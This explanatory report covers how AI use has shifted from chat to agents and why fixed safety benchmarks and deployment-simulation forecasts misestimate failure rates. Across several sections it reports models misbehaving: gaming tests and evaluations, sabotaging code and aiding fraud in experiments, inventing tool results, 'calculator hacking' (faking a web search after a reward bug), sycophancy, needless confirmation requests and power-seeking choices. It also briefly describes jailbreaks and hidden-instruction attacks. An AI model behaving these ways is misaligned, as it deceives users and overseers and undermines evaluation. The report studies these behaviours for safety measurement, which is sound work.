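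Anthropic's comparison is less useful for showing how experience affects a person. Claude judged conversations successful about five percentage points more often for people who had used it for at least six months than for newer users. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and was about four when it also controlled for the model, purpose, country and other factors. Choice of task therefore doesn't explain most of the gap.

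But the experienced users may have been different from the start. Someone who joined in early 2025 may have been a programmer who wrote good prompts on the first day. People who got poor results may also have given up before February, which would leave only satisfied users in the sample. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities.

### Work that changes products

The clearest case of work moving between products is OpenAI's own staff, because Johnston and colleagues could observe one workforce in both ChatGPT and Codex. Even there, token shares can mislead. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output for the median employee in a legal role grew 13-fold. If an employee with that growth kept using ChatGPT as before and did all the extra work in Codex, Codex would account for 92% of their output. Codex's share of use was above 90% in almost all departments, so some staff may have reached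 that level without using ChatGPT any less.

The company-wide Codex share of 99.8% is much harder to explain by growth in total output alone. Total output would have had to grow by a factor of hundreds for ChatGPT use to hold steady, but the median researcher's output grew a little over 50-fold. OpenAI's employees as a whole almost certainly moved work out of ChatGPT, but they also generated far more text than before.

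The mix of tasks can also change within an agent product. In the Claude Code study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%.

Anthropic's data leave several explanations open. Better models may make fewer mistakes that need fixing. Management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software, and those users may need help with documents more often than with bugs. Programmers may also have set up scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present, a kind of use that the study excludes and that Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The study also provides little evidence about whether individuals changed their habits, because its 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average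 of fewer than two each.

### Where the series break

Computing's published share of Claude.ai use rose from 34% in November 2025 to 35% in February 2026, but that rise may come from a change in occupation codes. Anthropic's March 2026 report switched from the 2010 version of the O*NET codes to the 2019 version. Anthropic attributes part of the drop in the average wage for Claude.ai tasks over the same period to a decrease in coding, which conflicts with the apparent rise. The fall from 40% to 34% during 2025 is better evidence of a shift, because both figures use the old codes.

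The API figures give coding agents extra weight. In a typical Claude Code session, the user writes about four prompts, and each leads to around ten actions. If every action takes its own request, the session adds about 40 records to the API data, while a whole conversation on Claude.ai counts once. In that case, one coding session counts as much as 40 customer complaints answered by the lighting shop's software.

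This splitting also makes the work look less concentrated than it is, because one coding job can be spread across several categories. The ten most common tasks made up 32% of API records in November and 33% in February, even as coding grew.

A week-long sample can make a temporary change look like a trend. On Claude.ai, the share of directive conversations, in which the user hands over the whole task, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly automation was growing. The growth in augmentation came mainly from people refining work with Claude rather than learning, so students returning to class don't explain the fall. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between chats, may have encouraged more collaboration.

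Anthropic's June 2026 report uses continuous sampling, which makes such accidents less likely. It also starts a new data series, because many of its results combine chat with Cowork.

OpenAI's ChatGPT series has a different problem, which is that it excludes Codex and enterprise accounts. If a programmer moves her work from ChatGPT to Codex, the data look the same as if she had stopped programming. Codex produces about a sixth of the text that individual users receive from the two products. If three-quarters of that text concerns software, compared with 5% of ChatGPT's text, programming would make up about 17% of the combined text, more than three times its share in ChatGPT alone. The gap is larger for businesses, where Codex produced 64% of enterprise customers' combined output tokens in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*.

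Counting how often a model uses tools doesn't reliably separate agents from chat, either. ChatGPT uses a tool when it searches the web for a restaurant's opening hours, while an agent can do a long piece of writing with very few tools. Codex uses tools in a much larger share of its turns, but so few individuals use it that ChatGPT very probably has more tool-using turns in total. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect proxy and suggest that future studies track how difficult the tasks are, how long agents run and how many run at once.

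### Companies that measure their own products

OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so both companies benefit if customers believe that work is moving to agents. OpenRouter earns money from the traffic its study describes, and staff of Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor, helped write the study. The Next Web, a technology news site, treats the growth of Codex among non-developers as central to the story OpenAI wants to tell.

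Selective emphasis is a more likely problem than false counts. Johnston and colleagues report that non-developer use among individuals grew 137-fold, but also that under 1% of individual users had used Codex in the past month. A press release that mentioned only the first figure would be accurate but very misleading. Companies also choose the starting date, which products to leave out and which model labels the conversations.

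Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have published results that do little to help their sales. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often at API tasks than in chat. It had suggested that experienced users might delegate more, but later found that they were more likely to work through a task with Claude. OpenAI reported that technical tasks had fallen as a share of ChatGPT use.

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides aggregate ChatGPT data that anyone may download and reuse, and OpenAI has published its classification prompts. Outsiders can recalculate a trend or try the prompts on public conversations, but they can't check whether OpenAI's classifier labelled the private messages correctly.

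Without the companies' data, researchers would have to rely on collections such as WildChat, which greatly overstates role-play and chitchat. The companies' figures are better evidence on ordinary use, particularly when they are simple counts of users or tokens. Labels assigned by a model leave more room for error and for choices that favor the company.

### Which claims hold up

The main claims about the shift, from best to worst supported, are:

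1. **Agents produce a much larger share of AI-written text than they did in 2025.** Token counts from OpenAI show this without depending on anyone's judgment of what a conversation was about. The increase is also too large for a change in sampling to explain.

2. **Individual ChatGPT accounts shifted away from work between mid-2024 and mid-2025.** The non-work share rose by about 20 percentage points, and much of the change took place among existing users. The claim doesn't extend to business accounts.

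3. **Coding is moving from chat to agents.** The evidence is strong for OpenAI's staff and fairly good for Claude, where coding's share fell in chat and rose in the API. For the wider public on ChatGPT, the move is plausible but nobody has measured it well.

4. **Claude.ai has become more personal.** Newcomers and established users both seem to have contributed. But the main comparison uses two single weeks, one of which overlapped with a large advertising campaign.

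5. **People give agents much longer tasks than before.** The direction is probably right. The size of the increase is doubtful, because it relies on a model's time estimates and on a measure that also rises when people send more requests.

6. **Chat users increasingly hand over whole tasks.** The directive share was higher in November 2025 than in January, but most of the rise up to August had disappeared by then.

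7. **AI use as a whole has moved from conversation to coding since 2023.** No dataset covers all AI use, and coding was already common in some of the earliest samples. The claim may well be true of tokens, but it is almost certainly false of people, since far more of them use ChatGPT than use a coding agent.

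## Why does a change in use make a fixed safety test out of date?

People now give agents work that they did themselves in 2023, and they bring more of their private concerns to chatbots. Developers still test new models partly on prompts chosen before those changes. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm. It also points out that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

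A fixed safety test is a set of prompts or scenarios chosen once and reused on later models. Reuse makes models easy to compare, because differences in their scores come from their answers and not from the prompts. But a score also depends on the mix of situations in the test, called the test distribution, which stays the same while people's use of the models changes.

### What the tests contain

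Some of the best-known tests are lists of harmful requests. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text alone and 110 involving images. They had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, then wrote requests by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. The score is the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts that get the model to comply. A list drawn from company policies covers what the companies forbid, but it doesn't show how often anyone asks for it.

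Other tests draw on the public chat collections. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set of 1,725 prompts and replies, and a program that detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. Rao and colleagues picked out harmful-looking messages from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had GPT-4 identify the tricks users had tried in order to get around a model's rules. They then applied between two and seven of these tricks to artificial requests. The test prompts are therefore synthetic, but the tricks come from people who used chatbots in 2023 and early 2024.

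OpenAI has already replaced its main test of forbidden content once. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety testing report released with the model, explains that recent models handled the older "standard" set almost perfectly, so it no longer showed whether a new model was better or worse. OpenAI replaced it with a harder set of longer conversations, which the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) calls Challenging Prompts. These come from real traffic, but OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly.

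*AgentHarm*, published by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues in October 2024, was an early standard safety test for agents. They wrote 110 malicious tasks and expanded them to 440 by adding hints and removing details. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger and email an order. The tools are imitations that return prepared answers, which makes the tasks safe to run but, as Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge, also easier and less realistic. The tasks are also short. Running the 264 tasks in the public test set takes roughly 0.5–1.5 million tokens, or about 2,000–6,000 per task, whereas a single programming prompt on OpenRouter often exceeds 20,000.

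Safety testers now test agents too. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on whether it destroys a user's work by accident, whether it asks for confirmation while operating a computer, and whether it obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations.

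Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* may be the largest public collection of such results. In December 2026 it covered 17 benchmarks and 78 model releases. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Such scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often users will encounter the behavior, because they count each of the 25 scenarios as 4% of use and real use isn't spread that evenly. An average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second agent would be a serious problem for a company whose work consists mostly of that scenario.

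### How the mix of tasks changes the failure rate

If a model fails at different rates in different kinds of use, its overall failure rate is a weighted average:

**overall failure rate = sum, over all kinds of use, of (share of use × failure rate in that use)**

A hypothetical model misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 chats, 5 of every 100,000 coding-help sessions and 40 of every 100,000 agent sessions. Its developer tested it assuming the old mix of uses below, but people's actual use matches the new mix.

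| Kind of use | Failures per 100,000 sessions | Old mix | Adds to rate | New mix | Adds to rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2 | 90% | 1.80 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Coding help | 5 | 9% | 0.45 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Agent sessions | 40 | 1% | 0.40 | 20% | 8.0 |
| All use | | 100% | 2.65 | 100% | 10.2 |

The overall failure rate almost quadruples even though the model is the same. Over ten million sessions, the developer would expect 265 failures and get 1,020. Agents account for 15% of failures in the old mix and 78% in the new one, so a safety team that planned its work around the old mix would spend most of its effort on chat.

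The calculation gives every failure the same weight, whether it is an insulting reply or a deleted customer database. A developer who cares about the difference has to calculate a separate rate for each kind of harm.

A change in the mix of uses can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model fails 3 times per 100,000 chats, 5 times per 100,000 coding sessions and 20 times per 100,000 agent sessions. In the old mix, its overall rate is 3.35 per 100,000, which is worse than the first model's 2.65. In the new mix, its rate is 6.8, which is much better than the first model's 10.2. A developer who relied on the old mix would release the wrong model. A fixed test can therefore rank models incorrectly, although people often defend such tests on the grounds that the ranking is right even if the absolute numbers are off.

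The shares have to use the same unit as the failure rates, but usage studies count in several units. Suppose a coding-help session in the example uses five times as many tokens as a chat, and an agent session uses 100 times as many. In the old mix, agents would then account for 1% of sessions but about 43% of tokens. A tester who multiplied token shares by failure rates per session would get 18.7 failures per 100,000, seven times the true figure.

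### Wrong shares, missing uses and changed uses

In the example, the tester knew how often the model failed in each kind of use and was wrong only about how much of total use each kind made up. That is the easiest error to fix, because the tester can get better shares from a newer usage study.

A test may also leave out a kind of use entirely. Suppose the invented test has no agent tasks, and the tester weights the rest to match the new three-to-one ratio of chat to coding help. The estimate is then 2.75 per 100,000, about a quarter of the true 10.2. No choice of weights can fix this, because the test doesn't measure how the model behaves as an agent.

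Tests built on WildChat have much the same gap. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, reports that about 67% of the conversations in its WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and that in 3% the user only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll found WildChat useful for predicting ordinary chat failures but much less useful for predicting failures connected with agents.

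Sometimes testers also don't know how much current use a test misses. For example, Anthropic left unattended scripts out of its Claude Code study, and an outside tester who wants to cover them has no published figure for their share of use and no good set of sample tasks.

An outdated test is hardest to spot when the tasks in a category change but its name doesn't. In 2025, most "agent sessions" were small jobs, but requests for a day's worth of work have since become more common. A test written in 2025 can include the right proportion of agent sessions and still be out of date because those sessions are mostly small jobs.

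Suppose 90% of the invented agent sessions are short and fail 20 times per 100,000, and 10% are long and fail 220 times per 100,000. The average is then 40, as in the table. If long sessions grow to 40% of agent sessions, the average rises to 100, and the overall failure rate in the new mix rises from 10.2 to 22.2. Agent sessions still make up 20% of all sessions, so a usage study that reported only that share would not show the increase.

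Whether a change in use happens between categories or within one depends on how finely researchers divide them. For example, if they count short and long sessions separately, a change in session length can leave the test with shares of each that don't match actual use. Finer categories reveal more, but each one needs enough test prompts of its own.

People who attack models also change their behavior, and faster than most users. OpenAI's older test of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) inserted a known trick into a single request. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced it with a test that lets the attacker probe, adapt and escalate over a whole conversation. OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions still use examples set aside from its training data, and the company warns that they don't measure how well the model resists new attacks.

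### Why reweighting helps only a little

When a test's mix of situations doesn't match real use, the standard correction is to reweight the results, as pollsters do when they have reached too few young voters. Each result's weight is its situation's share of real use divided by that situation's share of the test, so a result counts for more if its situation is more common in real use than in the test, and for less if it is rarer.

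Say a test has 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are agent tasks, and agents now make up 20% of real use. Each agent task gets a weight of 20% ÷ 1%, or 20. Each of the other 9,900 prompts gets 80% ÷ 99%, or about 0.81. The weighted average is correct if the developer knows precisely how often the model fails on each kind of prompt.

In practice, the developer has to estimate those rates from the test itself, and reweighting makes the estimate less stable because a few prompts now determine much of the result. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10,000² ÷ 46,465, or about 2,150, so the 10,000 prompts give roughly the precision of 2,150 well-chosen ones.

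Even that figure is too generous for agent failures, because there are still only 100 agent tasks. At 40 failures per 100,000, the developer should expect 0.04 failures among them. There is a 96% chance of seeing none. The estimated agent failure rate is then zero, and the overall estimate leaves out the 8 failures per 100,000 that agents cause. In most of the remaining cases, the developer sees one failure in 100 tasks and concludes that agents fail 1% of the time. Since agents make up 20% of use, that alone adds 200 failures per 100,000 to the estimate, about 20 times the true overall rate. The estimate is right on average, but the result from any single test will almost certainly be far too low or far too high.

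The only real solution is to run more agent tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs about three divided by the failure rate, which here is 7,500 tasks. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic when they note that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of catching a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of them. One failure shows only that the behavior happens. To estimate its rate to within about 20% either way, the tester would need around 100 failures, and so 250,000 tasks. That may be affordable with short imitation tasks, but it becomes very expensive if each task takes an agent an hour.

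OpenAI uses a simpler correction in its test for gender bias, which compares replies to users with typically male and female names. It chose prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed a lot of bias. The prompts were meant to be about ten times as hard as ordinary requests, so OpenAI divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. The factor of ten may have been reasonable for that model and the requests people made at the time, but there is no particular reason to expect it to hold when either changes.

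### How risk builds up over many steps

The invented agent fails 20 times as often as the invented chatbot. It need not be any less careful at each step. If the chance of misbehaving at one step is *q*, and a session has *n* steps, the chance that the model misbehaves at least once is

**1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ**

The part in brackets is the chance that a single step goes well, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* steps do. With *q* at 1 in 100,000, the risk per 100,000 sessions is 2 for a chat of two replies, 5 for a coding conversation of five replies, and 40 for an agent session of 40 steps. These rates match the table, so session length alone could explain the whole difference between chat and agents in the example.

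For small risks the result is close to *n* times *q*. For larger ones it levels off, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If *q* is 0.1%, the risk is 3.9% over 40 steps, 33% over 400 and 63% over 1,000.

Tests made of short tasks can understate the risk in longer sessions. AgentHarm tasks involve two to eight different tools, and three or four on average, while a SWE-chat session averages more than 100 agent actions. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because an agent in AgentHarm may use the same tool several times. But a model with the same small risk at every step would still look many times safer in the shorter tasks.

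The formula holds only if every step carries the same risk and a failure at one step does not change the chance of a failure at another. Real sessions probably break both conditions. Listing files is nearly harmless, while deleting them or publishing code is not. A model that misunderstands its instructions at the start may repeat the mistake throughout the session.

When a model's failures cluster in the same sessions, fewer sessions are affected. Suppose a model misbehaves at 0.1% of steps and gets either all 40 steps of a session wrong or none of them. Only 0.1% of sessions then go wrong, although those few go very badly. If no session contained more than one failure, 4% of sessions would be affected. The true figure must lie between these two extremes, and the 3.9% from the formula is close to the upper one, so the formula is better treated as a warning about long sessions than as a forecast.

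Another reason for caution is that the formula counts a session as a failure even if the user notices the mistake and fixes it, as programmers in SWE-chat often do. But someone who runs several agents at once, or leaves one working overnight, will catch fewer mistakes.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test of a few thousand prompts will usually miss a behavior that appears once in a million requests, even if the prompts are perfectly representative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this by estimating the probability that the model misbehaves on each prompt, since a prompt that gets one safe reply may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They either sample many replies to the same prompt or calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

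Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probability of producing a harmful response, and the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. In many of the cases that Jones and colleagues studied, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

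To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest query in a typical hundred has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithms of these chances are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by about two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 6.1 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, a chance of about 1 in 460, and 4.1 for the riskiest of 100,000, a chance of about 1 in 60. The tester can predict this 1 in 60 chance from a thousand queries that produced nothing harmful.

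The method worked fairly well when Jones and colleagues tested it on requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That accuracy is useful because the probabilities span many powers of ten, and a conventional test would have found no failures.

This success depends on the test queries and the later ones coming from the same distribution, an assumption that Jones and colleagues state. It held in their experiments because a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance from the same instructions, and the researchers divided these into test sets and simulated deployments. They did not study what happens when the kinds of queries change. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but note that attackers adapt and that people may use models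 in new settings as the models improve.

Their formula for the total risk shows how much depends on this. The chance that at least one of *n* queries produces a bad reply is

**1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)**

This is the formula for a session of many steps, except that each query now has its own probability. If 1,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 10%. Replacing ten of them with queries from a new kind of use, each with a probability of 5%, raises the total risk to 46%.

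A tester whose sample came entirely from the old kind of use could not foresee this. The ten riskiest queries in the sample would all be old ones, and the line through them would give a confident forecast that left out the new use. The method extends a small sample to a much larger number of similar queries, so it can't account for kinds of query that the sample lacks.

The same problem affects a second experiment, which is closer to business use through the API. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and Jones and colleagues forecast whether any would lead a model to choose options that increased its own power. The forecasts were accurate for the ones Claude wrote, but real developers may write kinds of instructions that it did not think of.

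### The error can run in either direction

An old test can make a model look either more or less safe than it is. If a developer designed a test around the new mix in the table and then released the model in a service used almost entirely for chat, the forecast would be 10.2 failures per 100,000 and the true rate 2.65. WildChat overrepresents role-play and sexual material, so it probably leads to errors of this kind for some behaviors. A test with the same proportions would tend to overstate how often a model writes something sexual, while understating agents' failures.

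A fixed test can also be fairly accurate if its prompts are recent and realistic. When OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, GPT-5's score for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was 64% lower. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The first figure compares scores and the other two compare shares of replies, but the fixed test correctly showed a large drop in sycophancy.

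Most of the tests described here were never meant to measure how often a model fails. HarmBench and AgentHarm are stress tests, which put a model under unusual pressure to see whether it fails. OpenAI says that error rates on its Challenging Prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 broke the rules on harassment in 21% of its replies to the Challenging Prompts and in about 0.06% of its replies to real users. The 21% is a valid stress-test result, but it doesn't predict how often the model will fail after release, and a model with half the score won't necessarily cause half as many failures.

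For the most severe harms, a stress test is often better than a representative sample of conversations, because a developer wants to know whether a failure is possible at all. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, however well that sample represents real use. A stress test doesn't have to closely match how common each use is, but it can miss serious failures if it leaves a use out. For example, testing whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon doesn't show whether it would refuse to order the parts.

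Developers have begun to report the two kinds of evidence together. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives the results on Challenging Prompts, then a separate forecast of how much forbidden content the model will produce. OpenAI made the forecast by having the new model answer real conversations from earlier traffic.

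## How wrong are forecasts of bad behavior drawn from past conversations?

OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. It gives an expected rate for each kind of failure, which the developer can compare with the real rate once people are using the model. Williams and colleagues made that comparison for three models in the GPT-5 series that OpenAI released between November 2025 and March 2026.

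### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a ChatGPT user in January 2026 asks for hotels in Lisbon, gets five suggestions from GPT-5.2, and then asks, "Which of these has a pool?" Researchers who want to forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4 could use this conversation as follows:

1. **Sampling.** They pick user messages at random from recent traffic. If they pick the question about the pool, they keep everything up to and including that message and discard the rest. The part they keep, which still contains GPT-5.2's suggestions, is the conversation prefix.

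2. **Replying.** GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real ChatGPT.

3. **Auditing.** An automated system searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the researchers' list.

4. **Grading.** Another model checks each reply against a fixed definition of every failure on the list. If GPT-5.4 says it looked at the hotels' websites but never did, the grader flags the reply for lying about tools. The share of flagged replies is the forecast, which the researchers freeze.

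5. **Checking.** After the release, the same grader reads real GPT-5.4 replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Both rates also count what the grader flags, so if it wrongly flags the same share of harmless replies before and after the release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too high.

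The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all with the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues left out API, enterprise and Codex traffic, OpenAI staff, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their results therefore apply to ordinary consumer chat and not to coding agents or business software.

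They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

Williams and colleagues made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4; they produced those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a revised set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They therefore could not have adjusted either set to fit the outcome, but the revised set came too late to inform the release.

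### Will a failure become more or less common?

A forecast can be useful even if it only gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard cases from real traffic. That test covers nine of the content categories, so there were 27 changes to predict across the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

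For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent crime in about 20 replies per 100,000, compared with 35 for GPT-5. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall. But on Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-5, so a developer relying on that test would have expected the rate to rise.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Challenging Prompts. Three of its six misses were for extremist content, on which every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change and the study counted that as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. The gap also narrows when small changes are included, to 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for Challenging Prompts. Still, the simulation got right every large change that Challenging Prompts did, and some that it missed.

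### How close were the rates?

The study measures errors as factors, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

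That correlation is less impressive than it sounds. Some failures are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible guess would put them in roughly the right order. A harder test is whether the simulation does better than assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

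| Failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
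| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well on the first row, where the real rate more than tripled. It did badly on harassment and invented facts, where assuming no change gave fairly good predictions. Across all 20 failures, both methods had a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but their formal test did not support this. The test scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the actual number of flagged replies. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 failures but slightly worse on average.

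The average depends heavily on a few common failures. Invented facts hurt the simulation most, and without that category it would have beaten the assumption of no change. But its success with tool results helped it nearly as much, so it would be unfair to drop only invented facts. The team had also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. With the wrong figure, the simulation was ahead on average, though not by a statistically significant margin. The correction put it behind.

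The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change did for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which failures will change that much. Selecting failures by how much they changed also biases the comparison against the assumption of no change, which is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for every failure selected.

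The simulation is still more useful than the averages suggest, because a developer who assumes no change never gets a warning. A team that saw the forecast for tool results could have investigated before the release. But the team would also have had some false reassurance, because all five GPT-5.4 forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low. In the nine content categories that Challenging Prompts covers, every error that large in the retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 was also an underestimate.

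Researchers can also estimate a rate from Challenging Prompts if they first work out how earlier models' scores on it related to their real failure rates. The simulation's predictions were closer to the real rates than these estimates were in six of the nine categories. For help with nonviolent crime, the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, the simulation predicted 12.0, and the estimate from Challenging Prompts was 0.7. The simulation's overall advantage was barely statistically significant, and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

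### Calculator hacking

The largest error concerned a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model would open its browser tool, use it to do arithmetic, and behave as though it had searched the web. This came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools.

Calculator hacking is evidence both for and against the simulation. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations, their automated audit found the behavior, although GPT-5 had not shown it in those conversations. OpenAI could have used this method to find the problem before releasing GPT-5.1. Testing for a fixed list of known failures would have missed it, because nobody had thought to look for it.

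For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

The audit's one success doesn't show how many new failures it would catch, because calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1 and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test. They also audited the real GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kind of misbehavior, and concluded that none was likely to occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes the audit never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

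### Changed conversations or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the researchers took their sample. It can also be wrong because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product, for example because a search tool returns different results. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own period of use. An invented failure shows how the comparison works:

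| What the researchers measure | Flagged replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 answers older GPT-5.2 conversations in the simulation (the forecast) | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 answers its own later conversations in the simulation | 10 |
| GPT-5.4's real replies in ChatGPT | 30 |

The first two rows use the same model and setting, so the factor of 1.25 between them comes from the conversations. The last two rows use the same model and period, so the factor of 3 between them comes from the setting. Multiplying the two gives the total error of 3.75. The two causes can also partly cancel out. If the older conversations had produced 20 flagged replies instead of 8, the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 1.5, even though the setting was just as unrealistic.

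In the real data, the setting caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic setting, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, according to Williams and colleagues. Changed conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the error for calculator hacking, where the forecast was off by a factor of 21. If they account for a factor of at most 2.5, the setting must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

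These results are good evidence that changes in how people use AI don't explain every failed forecast. But they cover only a small change. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 ones from March 12 to 26, so the two sets are between six weeks and three and a half months apart. Both come from the same app, so the study could not detect work moving from chat to agents. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

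Even a factor of 2.5 matters, because a developer who expected 40 harmful replies a day would get 100. Some of that difference may come from the earlier model's replies, which are part of the prefix, rather than from users. GPT-5.4 has to continue from what GPT-5.2 wrote, but its own replies might have been different and led the user to ask different questions.

Failure rates also vary from week to week while the same model is in use. For the typical failure, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to even out seasonal effects, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. They are cautious because OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks.

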